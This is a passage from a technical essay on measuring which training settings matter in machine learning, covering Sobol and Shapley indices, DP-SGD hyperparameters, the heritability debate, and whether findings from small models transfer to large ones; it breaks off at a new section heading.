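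van Rijn and Hutter (2017), in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, applied the method to 250,195 runs on 100 data sets, which had taken 3,184 days of processor time. They found that single hyperparameters had the biggest influence. These early results are now mainly of historical interest, because van Rijn and Hutter studied older kinds of classifier with at most six hyperparameters each. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) adds that functional ANOVA needs a large and representative sample of settings, which a search that concentrates on promising regions doesn't provide.

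### Measuring the benefit of tuning

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that variance is often the wrong quantity for deciding which hyperparameters to tune. A hyperparameter can produce a lot of variance because most of its values are terrible, even if its default is already the best. The paper instead defines the *tunability* of a group of hyperparameters as the best performance available when only that group can move away from the default. The Shapley value then divides the total gain among the hyperparameters.

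In the warmup example, let the default be the low learning rate with short warmup. Changing only the learning rate makes the loss worse, so its gain is zero. Changing only the warmup gains 0.02, and changing both gains 0.20. The learning rate therefore contributes nothing if changed first and 0.18 if changed second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.09. The warmup's is 0.11. The separate gains total only 0.02, so the other 0.18 is a positive interaction. If the default were the high rate with long warmup, every tunability score would be zero, but the Sobol indices would stay the same.

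Wever and colleagues also constructed a case in which two hyperparameters each add one point to a score when set to their best value. The first has two possible values and the second has ten. Their variance scores, 0.25 and 0.09, differ only because the second has more values that add nothing.

On a language-model task, most of the improvement in one tuned configuration came from the learning rate. The tunability scores showed that the optimiser's momentum had equal potential, and that the two interacted negatively because tuning either one captured much of the same gain. Across their benchmarks, Wever and colleagues found many interactions among several hyperparameters at once, but an approximation that included interactions among at most three reproduced the results almost perfectly.

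They also examined the surrogate inside a popular search program after 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of a 6,000-run budget. The surrogate had many large interactions early on, but most shrank as data accumulated. An importance analysis based on a short search may therefore report interactions that are only artefacts of too little data. The tunability calculations also rely on surrogates, because each group of hyperparameters would otherwise need its own search. Wever and colleagues proved that if the surrogate's error is at most ε, the error in the resulting scores is at most 2ε. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) similarly proposes a Shapley-based method that avoids exhaustive retraining.

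### Reusing an ordinary random search

*Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (Novello, Poëtte and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses neither pick-freeze nor a surrogate. It needs n runs instead of n(k + 2), and the runs can come from any random search. The method compares each hyperparameter's distribution among the best 10% of runs with its distribution in the whole sample. For example, the learning rate matters for reaching good results if the best runs all have similar learning rates, and seems not to if their learning rates vary as much as those in the whole sample.

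The measure of difference is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion. For a target group of runs Z, it has the form

HSIC(xᵢ, Z) = P(Z)² · d²(distribution of xᵢ within Z, distribution of xᵢ overall)

where P(Z) is the share of runs in the target group and d is a distance between distributions. The target can be any group. When Novello and colleagues chose the worst 10% of runs on an image task, the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) had the highest score. Most of the failures used one particular function, the sigmoid, which none of the best networks used.

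The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each of three tasks and finished each search in under two days by running many jobs at once. Network size was not among the most important factors for recognising handwritten digits. A network with 4 layers of 340 units reached 98.70% accuracy, compared with 98.82% for networks with 10 layers and up to 1,403 units per layer.

A factor that scores low on its own can still interact with another. If the target in the warmup example is the better half of the four results, it contains the two long-warmup runs, one at each learning rate, so the learning rate's distribution is unchanged and its score is zero. If the target is only the best result, both factors have nonzero scores. Novello and colleagues also calculate scores for pairs of factors. In one test, these revealed an interaction between batch size and the number of units per layer, although the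 number of units had ranked 13th out of 14 on its own.

### A factorial check on advice about private training

In *R+R*, Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe used a factorial experiment to test advice accumulated across many separate papers on DP-SGD, a way of training models that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. At each step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for each example (the direction in which that example would move the weights), scales down any gradient longer than a *clipping threshold*, and adds random noise in proportion to the threshold.

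Much of the earlier advice came from tests that varied one setting at a time or from the records of searches. Morsbach and colleagues trained models at 3,822 randomly chosen settings, covering six data sets, six network architectures and three levels of privacy. They fitted a forest-like surrogate to each of three groups of tasks and used functional ANOVA to divide up each surrogate's variance.

| Share of the surrogate's variance | Simple images | Harder images | Text |
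|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate alone | 23.2% | 23.2% | 28.1% |
| Clipping threshold alone | 24.0% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Interaction of these two | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Batch size alone | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Number of passes through the data alone | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The experiment confirmed that the best learning rate depends on the clipping threshold. On images, good configurations lay along a curve where the product of the two was constant, though this pattern was weaker on text. The algorithm itself suggests why. If every gradient is long enough to be clipped, each one ends up with length C, and the noise is proportional to C as well. With learning rate η and batch size B, the update is

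−η · (1/B) · (Σ C·uᵢ + C·noise) = −ηC · (1/B) · (Σ uᵢ + noise)

where each uᵢ is a gradient scaled to length 1. Only the product ηC matters, so multiplying the threshold by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten changes nothing.

The experiment did not confirm that batch size is the most important setting, that larger batches are generally better, or that batch size interacts with the other settings. Small batches did badly on one of the two simple image data sets and well on the other. More passes through the data helped on images but made little difference on text.

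These results are good evidence against a universal rule about batch size, but weaker evidence that batch size is unimportant. Morsbach and colleagues drew batch sizes evenly between 16 and the whole data set. For a data set of 50,000 images, only about 2% of the draws would be below 1,024, the low end of the range that earlier papers had recommended for one data set of that size. The experiment therefore mostly compared large batches with even larger ones. On images, batch size changed the predicted accuracy by at most 4% of its range, while the surrogate's average error was between 3.6% and 5.7%. Averaging partly cancels these errors, but an effect that small is still hard to measure.

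### Every training example as a factor

*Datamodels* are an example of what becomes possible when runs are very cheap. Ilyas and colleagues treated each of the 50,000 training images in a standard data set as a factor with two levels, present or absent. They trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of the images. For each test image they then fitted a linear surrogate:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ₅₀₀₀₀z₅₀₀₀₀

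The margin measures how strongly the classifier favours the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one. Each z is 1 if a training image was present and 0 if it was absent, and each θ estimates how much that image helps or harms the prediction. The fitting procedure pushes most θ values towards zero, since a prediction probably doesn't depend on every image. The same 300,000 classifiers were used for all 10,000 test images. A machine with eight graphics processors can train 40,000 classifiers a day, so training them all would take about a week.

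In the random design, every run helps to estimate every effect, as in Yates's weighing scheme. Removing one image at a time would need 50,001 runs to try each removal once. If seed noise were the only source of error, 300,000 runs of the random design would estimate each effect with a standard error roughly 160 times smaller than the same number of one-at-a-time runs would.

On new random halves of the data, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average results of actual training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested removals unlike anything in the original sample. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made the classifier get the answer wrong. Changing the labels of 35 chosen images had the same effect. A surrogate is much more credible when it predicts the result of a deliberate change that someone then carries out.

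Because a linear surrogate predicts well, interactions between images must add little when the training set is a random half of the data. There could still be strong interactions within particular groups, such as near-duplicates of the same picture. *DsDm* (2024) notes that fitting datamodels by regression is the most accurate approach but needs a lot of compute for training. For large language models, 300,000 complete training runs are infeasible, which is one reason researchers developed metagradients.

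### Are interactions common or mostly weak?

Wever and colleagues mention several earlier papers that found comparatively weak interactions between hyperparameters, and van Rijn and Hutter's results on 100 data sets are similar. But pairwise interactions explained up to 45% of the variance in Hutter and colleagues' solvers, and the interaction between the learning rate and clipping threshold alone explained about a tenth of the variance where it was measured. Much of this disagreement could come from the ranges that researchers chose.

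Suppose someone adds a third learning rate to the warmup example, so high that training always fails with a loss of 10. The original four losses don't change, but the learning rate's first-order index jumps from 0.1% to 99.9%, and the interaction falls from 45% to less than 0.1%. Anyone choosing between the two sensible learning rates would still need to know the warmup length, even though interactions now look negligible. Novello and colleagues recommend wide ranges when little is known in advance, which is reasonable for finding dangerous settings but a bad way to judge whether interactions matter among good ones.

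Hutter and colleagues saw something similar when they focused on the best quarter of configurations. For one set of optimisation problems, the share explained by main effects fell from 58% to 16%, and the share explained by pairs of settings rose from 6% to 33%. The share from pairs did not rise in every case, and part of the increase may come from the method. The method treats every configuration below the cut-off as equally bad, so whether one setting matters depends on whether the others are good enough to clear the cut-off. This creates an interaction even if the original effects add up.

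The choice of factors also affects how much interaction a study finds. If Morsbach and colleagues had varied the product of learning rate and clipping threshold instead of the threshold, much of the interaction might have become a main effect of the product.

An interaction can also change the best setting without explaining much variance. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) made about 1,000 training runs of language models with very little Arabic text to learn from. In their largest model, adding English text lowered the loss on Arabic by 12.9%, while tuning the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) lowered it by 3.1%. Once English was added, tuning lowered the loss by less than 1%. But adding English also changed the best weight decay, which fell from 2.5 to 0.25 for a model with 600 million weights.

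## Does a sensitivity index say what a particular change would do?

A sensitivity index summarises how a response varies over many configurations, but an overseer usually wants to know what one change would do to one configuration. Geneticists have argued about this gap since the 1930s, because one of their best-known statistics is also a share of variance. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that goes with genetic differences:

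H² = V_G / V_P

V_P is the variance of the trait, and V_G is the variance of the average trait value across genotypes (genetic make-ups). If genotypes and environments vary independently, H² is the first-order index of genotype.

### One population, one range of environments

In a 1974 essay, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Lewontin pointed out that if this were not so, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

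The mistake comes from treating a fact about a population as a fact about how genes work. If everyone carries the same version of a gene, that gene adds nothing to the variance, however important it is. The environment likewise adds nothing if everyone lives in the same conditions. The shares of variance due to genes and to environment also depend on each other, because a gene may have a large effect in some environments and a small one in others.

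Lewontin argued that researchers should instead study the *norm of reaction*, the table or curve that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. One of his examples shows the survival of fruit fly larvae with different genotypes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. Many of the curves cross, so the best genotype at one temperature is not always the best at another. For training runs, the norm of reaction is the function f itself.

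Some norms of reaction are nearly flat over the conditions a species usually meets and steep outside them. A variance analysis of animals living in the usual conditions would show little effect of genes or temperature, and would not show what a heatwave might do.

### How sampling changes an index

The invented example with learning rate and warmup has the same problem. If an experimenter samples the two learning rates equally often but varies how often the long warmup appears, the four losses stay the same.

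| Share of runs with long warmup | Average effect of raising the learning rate | First-order index of learning rate | Total index of warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.162 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 50% | +0.010 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 90% | −0.142 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 99% | −0.176 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With long warmup in 90% of runs, the average loss is 3.182 at the low learning rate and 3.040 at the high one. The variance of these two averages is 0.005041 and the total variance is 0.012259, which gives an index of 0.41.

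The first and third rows have similar indices, but raising the learning rate makes the loss worse on average in one and better in the other. An index has no sign because the calculation squares every difference. Subtracting each of the four losses from 6.40 would turn the best configuration into the worst without changing any index. The indices alone show that warmup matters, but not whether to make it longer or shorter.

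Shortening the warmup at the high learning rate raises the loss by 0.40 in every row, including the last, where warmup's total index is only 0.09. A setting that does a lot of harm can contribute little to the variance if it is rare.

Lewontin allowed one exception: if the effects of genes and environment add up, the make-up of the population is irrelevant. That is true of the effects but not of their shares of the variance. Suppose two factors each change the loss by 0.20, whatever the other's level. If both are split evenly between two levels, each accounts for half of the variance. If one of them is at the same level in 90% of runs, its share falls to 26%, although its effect is still 0.20.

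A total index of exactly zero stays zero when the sampling changes, provided that the factors stay independent and the new sample contains no new settings. But a small nonzero index may not stay small, as the warmup example shows.

Geneticists at least describe a real population, whereas in a designed experiment the experimenter chooses how often each setting appears. If the individual results are available, an overseer can recalculate the indices for the settings a company actually uses.

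### Are variance shares causal at all?

*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) examines when heritability correctly predicts the result of an intervention. Using hypothetical plants of two genotypes in three environments, with equal numbers in each group, it compares a case in which the effects of genotype and environment add up with one in which they interact.

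| Average height | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First genotype, both cases | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Second genotype, effects add up | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Second genotype, effects interact | 27 | 20 | 13 |

When the effects add up, heritability is 0.60, and giving every plant the same genotype would cut the variance in height by 60%, whichever genotype it was. When the effects interact, heritability is 0.50, but this is only the average of the reductions the two genotypes would produce. Giving every plant the first genotype would cut the variance by 66%, and giving every plant the second would cut it by 34%.

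The biologist Lancelot Hogben raised this objection in letters to Fisher in the 1930s. Fisher eventually replied that he saw the point, and that the analysis of variance deals only with additive effects.

Lu and Bourrat conclude that heritability answers a causal question when effects are additive and genotypes are spread evenly across environments. Under those conditions, it measures how much less a trait would vary if everyone had the same genotype. An overseer might want a similar estimate before making every team in a company use the same warmup, but it would be much less useful for deciding which warmup to choose.

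In *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, Bourrat (2019) argues that variance shares are causal but local, meaning that they describe causes within a particular population. In his imaginary example, only one of four genotypes raises the risk of skin cancer. Heritability is zero in a population without that genotype and positive in a population that includes it, although the biology is identical. Bourrat argues that both values correctly describe what genetic differences do in their own population. If causal claims had to hold in every context, most of those made outside fundamental physics would fail. Many findings in psychology may be hard to replicate partly because they depend on background conditions that nobody controlled.

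Bourrat therefore recommends reporting the population and background with the estimate, and accepts that this partly vindicates Lewontin's preference for norms of reaction. That seems right, because a variance share can be causal and still be a poor guide to what an intervention would do. An intervention often creates a combination of conditions that was rare or absent when the researchers measured the share.

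Average effects have a similar weakness, even when they come from randomised trials. Bourrat, in *When local causes are more explanatorily useful*, imagines two genotypes and two environments. The first genotype causes high anxiety in one environment and low anxiety in the other, and the second does the reverse. Genotype has no average effect on anxiety over the whole population, yet it completely determines anxiety within each environment. The local results are more useful because they show whose environment to change.

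The learning rate's average effect of +0.01 is misleading in the same way, because it combines an effect of +0.20 with a short warmup and −0.18 with a long one. For a team that has already chosen the long warmup, −0.18 is a better estimate than the average, which includes warmups the team will never use.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a different criticism of Lewontin. Lewontin's diagrams put a single measurable quantity, such as temperature, along the horizontal axis. But a crop trial usually compares locations, which differ in soil, rainfall and much else. A large location effect doesn't show which of these differences matters, or whether the same one matters for every variety. Learning rate is like temperature because the experimenter can set it directly. Choosing between two data sets is more like choosing between two locations.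 A high index for data set shows that the choice matters, but not whether the reason is the topics covered, the quality of the writing or the number of duplicates.

### Redrawing one cause when causes affect one another

The total index does have a direct counterfactual meaning, because it compares each unit with a counterpart that has one cause redrawn and is otherwise the same. Gao and Zhao also write it in terms of the correlation between their responses, Y and Y′:

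ξ = 1 − Cor(Y, Y′)

If the cause makes no difference, each unit matches its counterpart, so the correlation is 1 and ξ is 0. In the original warmup example, the total index for learning rate is 0.451, so the correlation between runs and their counterparts is 0.549.

This comparison is simple only when the causes are independent. If one cause affects another, it is unclear what "otherwise the same" should mean. Gao and Zhao address this with *counterfactual explainability*, which starts with a diagram of arrows running from causes to effects. The method separates each cause into a part determined by earlier causes and a part of its own. It resamples only the second part and traces the effects along the arrows.

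Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, explain a closely related idea with a relay race. If the first runner hands over the baton late, the second may do so too, but the second is responsible only for any delay added on their own leg.

Gao and Zhao applied their method to US income in 1994 and 2018. In their diagram, sex and race can affect education, and all three can affect income. Redrawing a person's sex changes income both directly and through education, while redrawing education changes only the part of education that sex and race do not determine. In most age groups, the three causes together explained 10 to 15% of the variance in the logarithm of income. Education explained the most, and sex explained less in 2018 than in 1994. The exact figures are uncertain because other ways of fitting the same diagram gave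 considerably different results.

The effect of changing a variable can depend on which variables affect which. In Gao and Zhao's example, the response is the product of two variables, each −1 or 1. If neither variable affects the other, both have an explainability of 1. If the second variable flips whenever the first one does, the system produces identical data, but changing the first leaves the product the same, so the first variable's explainability is 0.

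Training code can contain this kind of compensation. In DP-SGD, only the product of the learning rate and the clipping threshold matters when the algorithm clips every gradient. If the code sets the threshold to a constant divided by the learning rate, changing the learning rate will then have no effect. An overseer who can read the code can see that the threshold depends on the learning rate and not the reverse. The direction of causation is rarely so easy to determine in studies of people.

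### Can the same seed supply the missing counterpart?

Even with the right diagram and unlimited data, counterfactual explainability is in general only *partially identified*, meaning that the data narrow it to a range of values. This is because researchers can observe each person under only one set of conditions.

One of Gao and Zhao's examples can be restated as training losses. Suppose half the runs with an old setting end at a loss of 3.4 and half at 3.2. With a new setting, half end at 3.2 and half at 3.0. At least two explanations fit these results:

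- Every seed improves by 0.2, so the runs at 3.4 would have ended at 3.2 and the runs at 3.2 would have ended at 3.0.
- Half of the seeds improve from 3.4 to 3.0, and the other half stay at 3.2.

If the two settings are equally common, the explainability of the setting is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. More runs with new seeds would not distinguish the two cases. Gao and Zhao get a single answer by assuming that units keep their rank order, so that a seed with one of the worst results under the old setting also has one of the worst under the new. Only the first case fits this assumption. They acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong in practice.

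In training, an experimenter can often check quickly which explanation is right by running both settings with the same few seeds. Gao and Zhao note that the problem does not arise when the outcome is a deterministic function of the causes. A training run meets this condition if the seed counts as one of the causes and the code and hardware repeat the run exactly.

Repeating a run exactly can take some effort, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, and tiny differences can grow over a long run. Two architectures with the same seed can also start from different weights, as in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, and a newly added layer has no equivalent in the old model to copy weights from. Which run counts as the counterpart then depends partly on how someone wrote the code. An overseer who has only a log with one run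 per configuration faces the same problem as someone studying people.

Many decisions do not require matched pairs. In both explanations above, the new setting lowers the loss by 0.2 on average, and runs with unrelated seeds are enough to estimate that average. Pairs matter for questions about a particular model, such as whether a model with a worrying behaviour would have had it if the developers had left out one component. Averages over other seeds can only show how often the behaviour appears with and without the component.

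### Size and stability

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, distinguishes whether an effect depends on a cause from whether that dependence would still hold if background conditions changed. If someone throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle breaks, it would probably also have broken at a different time of day or in a light wind, so Woodward calls this causal relationship *insensitive*.

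His contrasting example comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In it, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Because of the job, people move, meet and have children, who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, since the children would never have existed without it. But the relationship is highly *sensitive*, because the chain could easily have broken if, say, one of the children's ancestors had spent less time in a certain bar.

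Overseers may need to know both how large a dependence is and how stable it is, and one does not determine the other. In the warmup example, raising the learning rate changes the loss by about the same amount at either warmup length, but in opposite directions. Lengthening the warmup lowers the loss in every case, but by anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40. Within this experiment, the claim that longer warmup does not hurt is therefore stable, while the claim that it lowers the loss by 0.40 is sensitive. Woodward likewise observes that a coarse claim may survive changes that would make a more precise claim false.

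A total index combines the size of a factor's effect with its stability. An index of 0.45 could belong to a factor with the same effect at every setting of the other factors, or to one whose effect reverses as they change. The gap between the total and first-order indices shows how much of the effect depends on other factors, but only on those the experimenter varied. If the data, length of training and model size stayed fixed, the indices contain no information about whether the effect would hold when they change.

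No experiment can vary every background condition, so someone has to decide which changes matter. Woodward says people give less weight to changes that seem far-fetched, and that fields differ in which changes they care about. Economists, for example, do not usually mind that their generalisations would fail if surgeons altered people's brains, but they do mind if they fail when prices change. A gene that produces a trait only between 15 and 18°C has a sensitive effect if the organism often lives outside that range.

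Where people disagree about what is far-fetched, Woodward suggests judging a claim against a specified set of changes. For example, an overseer could ask whether a long warmup still helps with twice as much training and a different mixture of data, which researchers can test. An overseer approving a single run may need to know only the size of an effect in that run's configuration, but approving a rule that many teams will follow for a year also requires evidence that the effect is stable.

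### Which result answers which question?

The table matches each kind of result to a question, using the original example with evenly sampled settings.

| Result | Question it answers | Warmup example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | How much less would the response vary, on average, if everyone fixed this factor? | 0.1% less for learning rate |
| Total index | How much of the variance would remain, on average, if everyone fixed all the other factors? | 45.1% for learning rate |
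| Average effect | How far, and in which direction, does a change move the response on average? | Raising the learning rate adds 0.01 |
| Effect at a stated setting | What does the change do when the other factors have particular levels? | Raising the learning rate subtracts 0.18 with a long warmup |
| Fitted response surface | What is the likely response at an untried combination within the ranges? | The loss at a medium warmup, if the experiment included enough levels to fit a curve |
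| Direct rerun | What happens to this configuration after this change? | Shortening the warmup at the high learning rate raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.40 |

A fitted response surface comes closest to Lewontin's norm of reaction. An analyst who knows how often each setting occurs can calculate the indices and average effects from the surface, but can't recover the surface from the indices. A direct rerun avoids any error in the fitted surface, but it covers only one change from one baseline with the seeds used. An overseer with a limited number of runs could use the surface to find the changes that look most harmful or most uncertain, then use the remaining runs to test those.

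## Does a map made on small models hold for large ones?

Researchers usually map training on small models because training large ones many times is too expensive. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Developers usually increase the data in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much compute. A 32-run factorial on a small model therefore takes as much compute as one run of a model only about 5.7 times as large.

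Model size is also a factor, and it can interact with all the others. If every run uses the same model size, each effect is aliased with its own interaction with size, just as clipping was aliased with an interaction in the four-run example. For instance, Sengupta's estimate of Muon's contribution applies only to the one small model size tested.

### Gains measured in compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025; since revised) compared training methods by how much compute they save. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss and a new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss, then f(C) is the *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute. The gain is written as a function of C because it may differ between small and large runs.

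The researchers began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each sub-layer instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (ways of representing token order) | 1.44 |
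| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (formulas inside the feed-forward layers) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

If such gains were independent, they would multiply, and the changes to normalisation, position encoding, feed-forward formula and schedule would together have given a 3.55-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted all of them at once, they measured only a 1.33-fold gain. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7-fold, but they measured 7.9-fold.

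The gap between the predicted gain of 21.7 and the measured 7.9 comes mostly from the component changes, which were predicted to give 3.55 but measured at 1.33. Dividing them out leaves a gain of about 6 for replacing the LSTM with an older transformer, in both the prediction (21.7/3.55) and the measurement (7.9/1.33). The measured gain from the component changes also depends on the method. Fitting curves across several model sizes gives 1.33, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The components probably do interact, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 21.7 and 7.9 suggests.

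The paper explains this by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would make the car worse than a Model T because the other parts don't suit that engine. Reverting one component of a modern transformer may do similar damage. In the warmup example, ablating from the best configuration overstated the combined loss in the same way.

### Gains that grow with scale

To see whether gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted each family's best results with a power law:

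L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α, which measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases, was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for transformers with the older components and 0.067 for LSTMs.

Setting two such curves to the same loss shows how the gain changes:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If two architectures have equal scaling exponents, the advantage of one over the other is the same at every scale. The advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs instead grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time that compute goes up tenfold. This is why the advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 but 29-fold at a lower loss of 4.4.

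Neither the newer components nor the choice between AdamW and SGD changed the exponent much, so the paper treats these gains as constant. That is reasonable within the range tested. But the researchers scaled the newer components only as a group, so one component's gain could grow with scale while another's shrinks, and the combined result would not show it. The small difference between the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, would also matter over a long extrapolation. If both fits held, the components' gain would rise by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, or 80% over a millionfold increase.

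The paper's largest claims depend on an extrapolation of this kind. Its experiments used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and it extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²², the level of notable models in 2023. At that scale it estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. This is the product of a factor of 352 from transformers, 3.7 from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6 from everything else, which includes a factor of 2 borrowed from other papers. If the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs is held fixed, narrowing the gap between the exponents by 25% lowers the total to 485, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they do not establish how large it becomes.

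The rule for dividing compute between model size and data is one small-model map that failed. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and much less on data. Later researchers found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments and partly to a fixed-length learning-rate warmup.

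### Do better optimisers stay better?

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, long the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Many earlier claims that new optimisers were twice as fast as AdamW therefore reflected comparison with a poorly tuned AdamW.

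After careful tuning, no alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon and Soap, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best at one to four times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Some loss curves crossed late in training, so the optimizer that was ahead halfway through could end up behind. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

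Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. In their experiments, Muon, Soap and a related optimiser called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage depended on adjusting the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the models grew. It disappeared quickly when the researchers left both settings unchanged. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

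Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. If the exponent is 0.05, a low published estimate for language models, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a roughly 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore cancel the benefit of a better optimiser.

The disagreement may come from weight decay. Wen and colleagues' tests on smaller models suggested that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning with scale, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that adjusting weight decay also mattered. Wen and colleagues also checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon. However, the two teams used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the weight decay explanation is uncertain. The apparent interaction between optimiser and scale could involve a third factor,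 the rule for adjusting the other settings.

### Keeping the best learning rate in one place

Qiu and colleagues based their adjustments on *muP* (maximal update parametrisation). It is designed to keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider, so that developers can tune a narrow model and reuse its learning rate for a wider one.

Each unit in a layer multiplies its d inputs by d weights and adds up the products. The optimiser Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate η at each step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes the unit's output by an amount proportional to ηd. Doubling the width d doubles this change, so a rate that worked in a narrow network can make a wide one unstable. Under muP, η is proportional to 1/d, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 1,024. muP has other rules for the starting weights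 and for the learning rates of the first and last layers.

The experimenter then varies a base learning rate, and the formula converts it to the rate for each width. Redefining the factor this way removes its interaction with width, much as using the product of learning rate and clipping threshold would have removed an interaction in private training. The right formula depends on the optimiser. Muon already controls the overall size of each update, so its learning rate for the hidden layers should stay the same when they all widen together.

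The theory behind muP describes networks of unlimited width trained for a fixed number of steps, and real training can depart from it. Qiu and colleagues tested widths from 128 to 4,096. For every optimiser, the best base learning rate varied less across widths with muP than without it, but it still rose as width increased for several optimisers that rescale their updates to a standard average size. For Soap, the theory's predictions failed from the first steps of training. Dividing large weight matrices into fixed-size blocks mostly solved both problems, as did directly controlling the maximum amount by which an update can stretch any input.

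In runs where the data grew with the model, a learning rate tuned at width 256 was nearly optimal up to width 2,048. Qiu and colleagues advise caution when width changes by more than a factor of ten, because a larger study using Adam found that muP could set the rate much too high. Under the theory, weight decay should stay constant as width grows, but reducing it in proportion to 1/width worked better.

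Wen and colleagues instead fitted the best value of each sensitive setting as a function of model size N and data D:

h(N, D) = a · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + b

Settings predicted from 12 combinations of model size and data gave AdamW, at 1.2 billion parameters, a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. The best learning rate changed with scale for all ten optimisers analysed this way, and the best warmup changed for five. The trend across small models was therefore useful, though a fixed value taken from one of them would often have been wrong.

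### Choosing data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. They ranked the collections by the small models' average benchmark accuracy, then checked that ranking against the largest models' results.

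Ranking collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong. Some errors came from chance, since accuracy at the largest size could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Others came from collections that did worse than the alternative at small scale but better at larger scale. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes were no more accurate than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

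How well small models ranked the collections depended heavily on the response measured. They could rank collections for ARC Easy, an easy science test, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, but they were almost useless for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two programming tests the small models nearly always failed, so their accuracy did little to distinguish the collections. Measuring the probability they gave to the correct answer instead raised the share of correct choices between collections to about 80%.

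The 80% figure applies to one way of setting the hyperparameters at each size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) argues that developers want the data set that performs best once the hyperparameters are tuned for it. In its experiments with GPT-2 models, even minor changes to the learning rate could change which of two data sets looked better in small runs. A ranking made at one learning rate can therefore fail at a larger scale because of an interaction between data and learning rate that was already present in the small models.

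### A data recipe found by agents

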